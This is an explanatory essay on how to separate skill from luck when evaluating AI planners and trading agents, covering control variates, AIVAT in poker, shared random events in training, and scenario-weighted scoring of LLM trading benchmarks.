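A real plan involves many decisions and many events. Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat chance as an imaginary second player called "nature" and split the total result G exactly. Leaving out the discount they apply to later rewards, the formula is

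G = V(s₀) + Σ [A(sₜ, aₜ) + B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

V is the planner's average result from the starting situation s₀. A is how much better the chosen action aₜ is, on average, than the planner's usual mix of actions in that situation. B is how much better the next situation turned out than the average situation after that action. Suppose the planner sends half its cargoes by sea and half by rail, and rail always earns 6. Its average result is then 9. Choosing sea adds 3 and the storm subtracts 32, so the result is 9 + 3 − 32 = −20.

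Pan and Schölkopf call the A terms skill and the B terms luck. An evaluator should count V as skill too, because a planner that always takes the same action in a given situation has an A of zero at every step, however good or bad its actions are.

### Which mistakes matter?

The evaluator's estimate of the storm's cost doesn't have to be right.

| Estimated cost of a storm | Adjusted result, storm | Adjusted result, no storm | Average | Standard deviation |
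|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | −20 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| 10 | −12 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| 40 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 12 | 24 |

The average is 12 in every row because the luck term averages zero no matter what cost the evaluator assumes. A poor estimate of the cost removes less noise, and an estimate of more than twice the true cost adds noise.

A wrong probability does more damage. If the evaluator thinks storms have a 10% chance, the expected cost is 4, and the adjusted result is 16 in both kinds of weather. That is 4 too high, and the evaluator can't detect the mistake from the results because every voyage has the same adjusted result. Two planners can still be compared fairly if they face the same risk and the evaluator assumes the same expected cost for both, because both scores are then 4 too high. The comparison can be unfair if one planner takes a stormier route.

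Pan and Schölkopf's luck terms likewise average to zero only if they are calculated with the true probabilities of moving from one situation to the next. When Pan and Schölkopf don't know those probabilities, they train a neural network to approximate them. That may work for a simple video game with millions of recorded moves, but nobody has comparable data on wars.

### Taking the luck out of poker

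Poker is a good test because luck is a serious problem even though the probabilities are known. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

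*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) extended control variates to such games. The name stands for "action-informed value assessment tool".

1. Before the match, the evaluator fixes a value function, which estimates how many chips the program will win on average from any situation. Burch and colleagues built theirs from a program's games against itself.
2. Whenever the dealer turns over a card, the evaluator compares the value of the new situation with the average value over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference.
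3. The evaluator makes the same correction for the program's own choices. Good poker players act partly at random so that opponents can't read them, and the program's strategy gives the probability of each choice.
4. The opponent can't see the program's private cards, and so would have acted the same way whatever they were. The evaluator therefore replaces the single result with an average over all the hands the program could have held. Hands with which it would probably have played this way get more weight.

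Here is a made-up example of the corrections for cards and choices. The last card has a 10% chance of improving the program's hand. The situation is worth 60 chips if it does and −5 if it doesn't, or 1.5 on average. The good card comes, so the evaluator subtracts 58.5 from the program's result. The program then bets, which it does a quarter of the time in this situation. Betting is worth 72 chips and checking is worth 56, or 60 on average given how often the program does each, so the evaluator subtracts another 12. The program wins 80 chips, but the evaluator counts the hand as a win of 9.5.

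Even with a bad value function, each correction averages zero, for the same reason the storm's luck term does. A player therefore can't gain by playing to suit the scoring method. The opponent's choices get no correction because the evaluator doesn't know their probabilities.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on Texas hold'em and on Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game invented for research. The table shows the standard deviation of the result per hand, in chips.

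| Match | Raw result | Corrected for cards | Also averaged over hidden hands | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, program against itself | 3.51 | 2.33 | 1.93 | 0.006 |
| Leduc, against random calls and raises | 5.76 | 4.41 | 4.30 | 1.44 |
| Texas hold'em, program against itself | 25.96 | 21.29 | 16.07 | 8.10 |
| Texas hold'em, against a stronger program | 26.31 | 21.55 | 16.05 | 8.30 |

In Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation about threefold. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so reaching the same conclusion takes about a tenth as many hands. In Leduc, the value function was nearly perfect when the program played itself, so almost all the luck was removed. It was less accurate against an opponent with a different style, so more luck remained.

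A better value function helped in a real match too. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes a match in which the program DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. Its raw winnings were 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 220. AIVAT reduced the margin to 40 and barely changed the estimate, to 486, as one would hope from an unbiased correction. Reducing the raw margin to 40 would have taken about 30 times as many hands, or more than 1.3 million.

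The correction can also change the apparent winner. Pluribus, a program that played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand in raw results, with a standard error of 88. After correction with AIVAT, the result was a gain of 48 thousandths, with a standard error of 25. The two figures are compatible because the raw result was too noisy to show whether Pluribus was winning or losing.

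### Choosing the correction after seeing the results

AIVAT is unbiased only if the value function doesn't depend on the results it corrects. In May 2026, Kim and Sandholm showed how badly it can fail otherwise. They tuned a value function on the Pluribus hands to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players in the data then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand. Poker players consider even 0.1 big blinds per hand immense, and the players can't all win, because one player's gain is another's loss.

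For each of the 14 players, they then tuned value functions to "prove" both that the player had won and that the player had lost, with p-values below 10⁻⁶² each time. They stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct and that they know of no published study that made this mistake.

In the storm example, an evaluator who likes the planner and sees that it met a storm can set the storm's cost at 100, which turns −20 into +60. The adjustment averages zero only if the evaluator would have used the same cost in good weather. Kim and Sandholm therefore recommend fixing the value function before seeing the evaluation data. A developer who reports luck-adjusted results for an AI agent should do the same, and ideally publish the function in advance.

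Kim and Sandholm also propose giving each hand a weight that is larger when the correction is more certain, because a value function is more reliable in some situations than in others. On the Pluribus data, the raw results had a standard error of 88. The unweighted correction raised it to 99, and the weighted correction lowered it to 75. For the same precision, the weighted correction therefore needs about 27% fewer hands than the raw results and 43% fewer than the unweighted correction.

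The weighting can also introduce bias. If the program tends to win the hands with certain corrections, the weighted average will be too high. Kim and Sandholm estimate the bias in their test at about 3 thousandths of a big blind, much less than the reduction in the standard error, and argue that a player would find this bias hard to exploit.

### Giving every planner the same events

An evaluator who only wants to know which planner is better can test them all in the same weather, without knowing how much a storm lowers a result. Suppose one planner ends at 20 without a storm and −20 with one, and a rival ends at 16 and −24. If the weather is drawn separately for each, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of 22.6, and confirming the gap of 4 by the usual standard takes about 251 voyages each. If they sail in the same weather, the first planner finishes exactly 4 ahead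 every time.

Poker organisers use this idea when they deal duplicate hands. Two people play against the program in separate rooms with the same cards but the seats reversed, so the program's luck in one room goes to its opponent in the other. The organisers of the Claudico match did this, but Schmid reports that it brings only a modest improvement. The players soon make different choices, and then the same cards no longer have the same effect.

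Sharing events can even add noise if the events affect the planners in opposite ways. Suppose the rival runs a salvage business that earns 10 in good weather and 20 in a storm. The difference between the two results then has a standard deviation of 20 with shared weather and 16.5 with separate weather.

In a simulation, the evaluator must also make sure that every planner faces the same events. If the software draws random numbers in sequence, a planner that makes one extra request changes the draw for every later event. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) avoids this by tying each random draw to a description of the event, such as the second attempt to look up a particular order. Any planner that makes that attempt gets the same draw, whatever it did before.

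### When sharing events helps training

Luck during training can lead an agent to learn the wrong lesson. In a common method, a language model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. If one attempt fails only because a database was down, training discourages behaviour that may have been good. Sakib studied training in which all the attempts in a group face the same faults, and calls this "pairing".

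The "luck share" is the fraction of the variance in scores that the fault schedule explains. Pairing removes exactly this share from the variance of the difference between two attempts. In Sakib's simulated back office, where a quarter of eligible requests to the software tools hit faults, the luck share was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 after. At a share of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which has the same effect as doubling the number of comparisons.

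Better comparisons don't guarantee better training, though. Training uses the scores to decide how to change the model, and Sakib shows that pairing can make those changes noisier. Suppose the only fault is a grader that sometimes marks a correct attempt as a failure. With pairing, one error wipes out every success in the group, and the model learns nothing from it. Pairing makes the changes less noisy only if

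E‖g‖² < (1/G²) × E[Σ rᵢ ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖²].

E stands for the average over groups. G is the number of attempts, g is the change that error-free grading would produce, and rᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 otherwise. Sᵢ is the direction in which attempt i pushes the model's parameters, and S̄ is the average of these directions. Pairing helps any group with at least two successes if the successful attempts push in unrelated directions, but if they all push the same way, losing the whole group can do more harm than mixed-up marks. In Sakib's counterexample, which has a one-step choice, eight attempts and a 10% error rate, pairing cut the variance of the score differences by 9% but made the variance of the changes 2.2 times as large.

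Pairing has a clear advantage when all eight attempts in a group are correct. In such groups, independent grading errors create false differences 57% of the time, while shared errors create none.

Sakib trained a small model with 2 billion parameters from three random starting points per method. With tool faults, the paired version finished at 66.8% success and the unpaired one at 61.8%. The paired version finished ahead in all three comparisons, by 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points. But it missed the main target Sakib had registered in advance, for success over the whole of training, because one of the three comparisons slightly favored the unpaired version. With grading errors, pairing made no measurable difference to that target. Pairing made the basic form of the changes less noisy at all eight stages of training that Sakib checked, by 40% to 63% for tool faults and 21% to 30% for grading errors.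 This is good evidence that pairing reduced noise in this setting, but weak evidence that it made the model learn faster.

Pairing may reduce variety. With 24 tasks and eight attempts at each, it exposes the model to 24 fault schedules per step instead of 192. An evaluator has the same problem on a larger scale. If ten planners all face the same storm season, the comparison is fair only for that season, so the evaluator should give every planner the same events but use many different schedules.

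### Markets that happen once

Nobody knows the true probabilities of next year's share prices or can rerun the year to see other outcomes. But a small investor hardly moves prices, so an evaluator can test an AI trader by replaying a past market, much as FutureSim replays the news to forecasters.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (November 2026), Wang replayed three periods of the US stock market: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta made 91 runs in total. None was among the most powerful models available. Each agent started with $100,000, chose among 56 large companies once every five trading days, and could see a headline only after the minute it was published. Timing changed the measured result of a simple rule of buying on good company news and betting against bad news.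 The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when the headlines appeared at the right time.

Two runs of the same model in the same market, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. If the results of the runs follow a bell curve, confirming a gap of 8.7 points takes about five runs of each model, and a gap of 2 points takes about 83. Even then, the evaluator would know only which model did better in that one market.

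Wang therefore separated each return into exposure and alpha. A regression finds the mix of the overall market and three investment styles (small companies, growth companies and recent winners) that best matches the agent's daily returns. Exposure is what that mix would have earned, and alpha is the rest, which could come from skill at picking shares. An agent that kept half its money in cash in 2022 would have lost about half as much as the market without picking shares well.

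The table shows each model's average return, in per cent, and alpha, in per cent a year, when Wang hid the dates and company names.

| | 2026 return | 2026 alpha | 2022 return | 2022 alpha | 2020 return | 2020 alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 | 3.5 | −3.7 | −3.0 | 0.9 | −8.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | −1.6 | −8.4 | −8.9 | 13.7 | −9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | −1.2 | −5.3 | −1.0 | 16.9 | −2.3 |
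| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 25.4 | 3.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 | −3.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 7.4 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −8.7 | −1.6 | 2.7 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1 | – | −18.6 | – | 17.2 | – |

All six models had higher returns than the market in 2022, mainly because they kept an average of only 44% of their money in stocks. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

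The average is much better evidence than the 91 separate tests. A single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so confirming a real alpha of 3% would take roughly 45 years of trading. A run without a significant alpha therefore doesn't show that the agent lacks skill.

Wang got more evidence from each run by scoring each decision separately. For every purchase or sale, Wang substituted a random company from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. Because the random choices faced the same market conditions, the comparison removes that day's luck without requiring the probabilities of market events. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile on average, and these agents ranked at the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, which doesn't suggest that a minority were skilled. The shares that the agents sold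 beat the market by an average of 0.32% over the next five days.

In any replay, a model may remember what happened. All six models had training data from after 2022, and GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how individual shares moved that year, with a correlation of 0.69 between its answers and the truth. However, showing it the real names didn't improve its forecasts, and memory would normally make agents look too good. The list of companies is a larger problem for raw returns. Wang used today's large companies, which had by definition done well, and holding all 56 in 2020 would have earned 40.1%. The comparison with random companies from the same list largely avoids this problem.

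These results are strong evidence against judging general-purpose trading agents by their returns. They say little about agents with private data or faster news.

### What live contests add

In a live contest, models can't rely on remembered outcomes, because the outcomes haven't happened yet. In *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), 21 models traded US shares and Polymarket contracts for 50 days from August to October 2025. All 21 gained between 1.8% and 6.3% on shares, which suggests that much of the gain came from the overall market. On Polymarket, the results ranged from a gain of 20.5% to a loss of 57.6%. GPT-4.1 came first in shares but lost 33.7% on Polymarket.

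The models' risk-adjusted performance in one market had almost no correlation with their performance in the other. Yu and colleagues conclude that each market needs its own strategy. That may be true, but the correlation would also be close to zero if the rankings were mostly luck.

They also tested whether the agents were guessing at random by recalculating returns as if each agent had acted several days late. Delay lowered returns by about 2% on Polymarket, but a two-day delay made almost no difference for shares. This is some evidence that the agents used fresh information on Polymarket. But all the models read similar news over the same 50 days, so a few events could have produced the effect.

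Other contests have even less protection against luck. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that the first season of Alpha Arena, which ended in November 2025, left Qwen3 Max with $12,231 and GPT-5 with $4,126, while DeepSeek came second. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, ranks ten models by total return in a six-week currency-trading contest at the University of Hong Kong. There, DeepSeek lost substantially and GPT roughly broke even. Qwen was again among the top three, but a model picked at random would have a 30% chance of that. The two contests also used different markets and model versions.

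*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) notes that researchers mostly evaluate trading agents by their profits over hours to days. Wang points out that each trading day happens only once, so a model released next year can never trade on the days used for today's leaderboard. Contest organisers could still run ten copies of each model at the same time and compare every trade with random alternatives. That would show how much of a result came from the model's own randomness, but all the copies would still depend on the same few weeks.

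### Does removing shocks reward fragile plans?

Some people will object that a good plan should survive storms, so removing a storm's effects from the score also removes evidence of how robust the plan is. This is a serious objection to some methods. For example, a lean plan might save money by carrying no spare supplies, while a robust plan pays for them.

| Plan | Result, no storm | Result, storm | Average with a 20% chance of a storm | Storm runs dropped |
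|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 20 | −20 | 12 | 20 |
| Robust | 15 | 10 | 14 | 15 |

The robust plan is better on average, but the lean plan scores higher if the evaluator drops the runs with storms or adds back whatever each planner lost in the storm. Developers who expect either rule will stop paying for spare supplies.

The control variate doesn't have this flaw. If the evaluator assumes a storm lowers either plan's result by 40, the lean plan scores 12 whether or not a storm comes. The robust plan scores 42 after a storm and 7 without one, which averages 14. Its score after a storm is high because the evaluator compensates it for a typical storm's damage, and it suffered much less. The method adjusts for whether a storm came, which was luck, but the score still reflects the planner's skill in preparing and coping.

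Evidence suggests that some agents cope with faults better than others. Sakib tested agents on tasks in which the first attempt at every change to the records failed, but a second could succeed. A model trained without faults completed 56.8% of these tasks, down from 89.9% of ordinary ones, while models trained with faults averaged 72.2% with pairing and 68.7% without it. An evaluator who excused every failure that followed a fault would miss this difference.

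The 2020 crash is a similar case. Wang's trading agents weren't to blame for the pandemic, but removing the crash from their results as bad luck would also remove the effects of their own decisions. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its lowest point in March and only 42% at the end of June. They sold after most of the fall in prices and missed much of the recovery.

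### Scoring across a fixed set of shocks

An evaluator with a simulator can best answer the objection by testing every planner on the same list of shocks, such as a port strike, chosen in advance. Each planner's score is its average result across those shocks, weighted by each shock's probability.

| Scenario | Weight | Lean plan | Robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 70% | 20 | 15 |
| Storm | 20% | −20 | 10 |
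| Port strike | 10% | −10 | 5 |
| Weighted score | | 9 | 13 |

Every planner faces a storm, so none scores better just because it happened to avoid one. A planner that copes badly loses points in proportion to the risk of a storm. Each scenario still needs several runs, because an AI agent may act differently each time.

The list should include different kinds of shock, because a plan that handles one well may handle another badly. In a smaller study with nine shares and funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least half its money in cash. This improved its return by 24.3 points in 2022 but worsened it by 24.8 points in 2020, when the market recovered quickly. The average change over all three periods was 0.1 points, so testing the rule only in 2022 would have greatly overstated its benefit.

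A fixed list is especially useful for rare shocks, which random runs can easily miss. If a shock has a 1% chance, the evaluator can test the planner on it 20 times and give the average result a weight of 1%.

The weights are estimates, and changing them can change the ranking. If storms are the only risk, the robust plan is better than the lean plan only when the probability of a storm is above one in seven. The evaluator should therefore publish the result for each shock separately, so readers who expect different weather can apply their own weights.

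Developers may also train their agents on a published list of shocks. Keeping some shocks secret helps show whether an agent can handle shocks in general or has only learned the published ones. Sakib similarly tested the trained models on two kinds of fault that never appeared in training.

Fixed weights are fair only if the planner can't affect the chance of the shock. If a planner sails in storm season, or negotiates so clumsily that it starts a trade war, giving the shock the same weight for every planner would excuse a bad decision. In such cases, the evaluator should use the simulator to estimate how often each planner's choices lead to the shock, and use that frequency as the weight.
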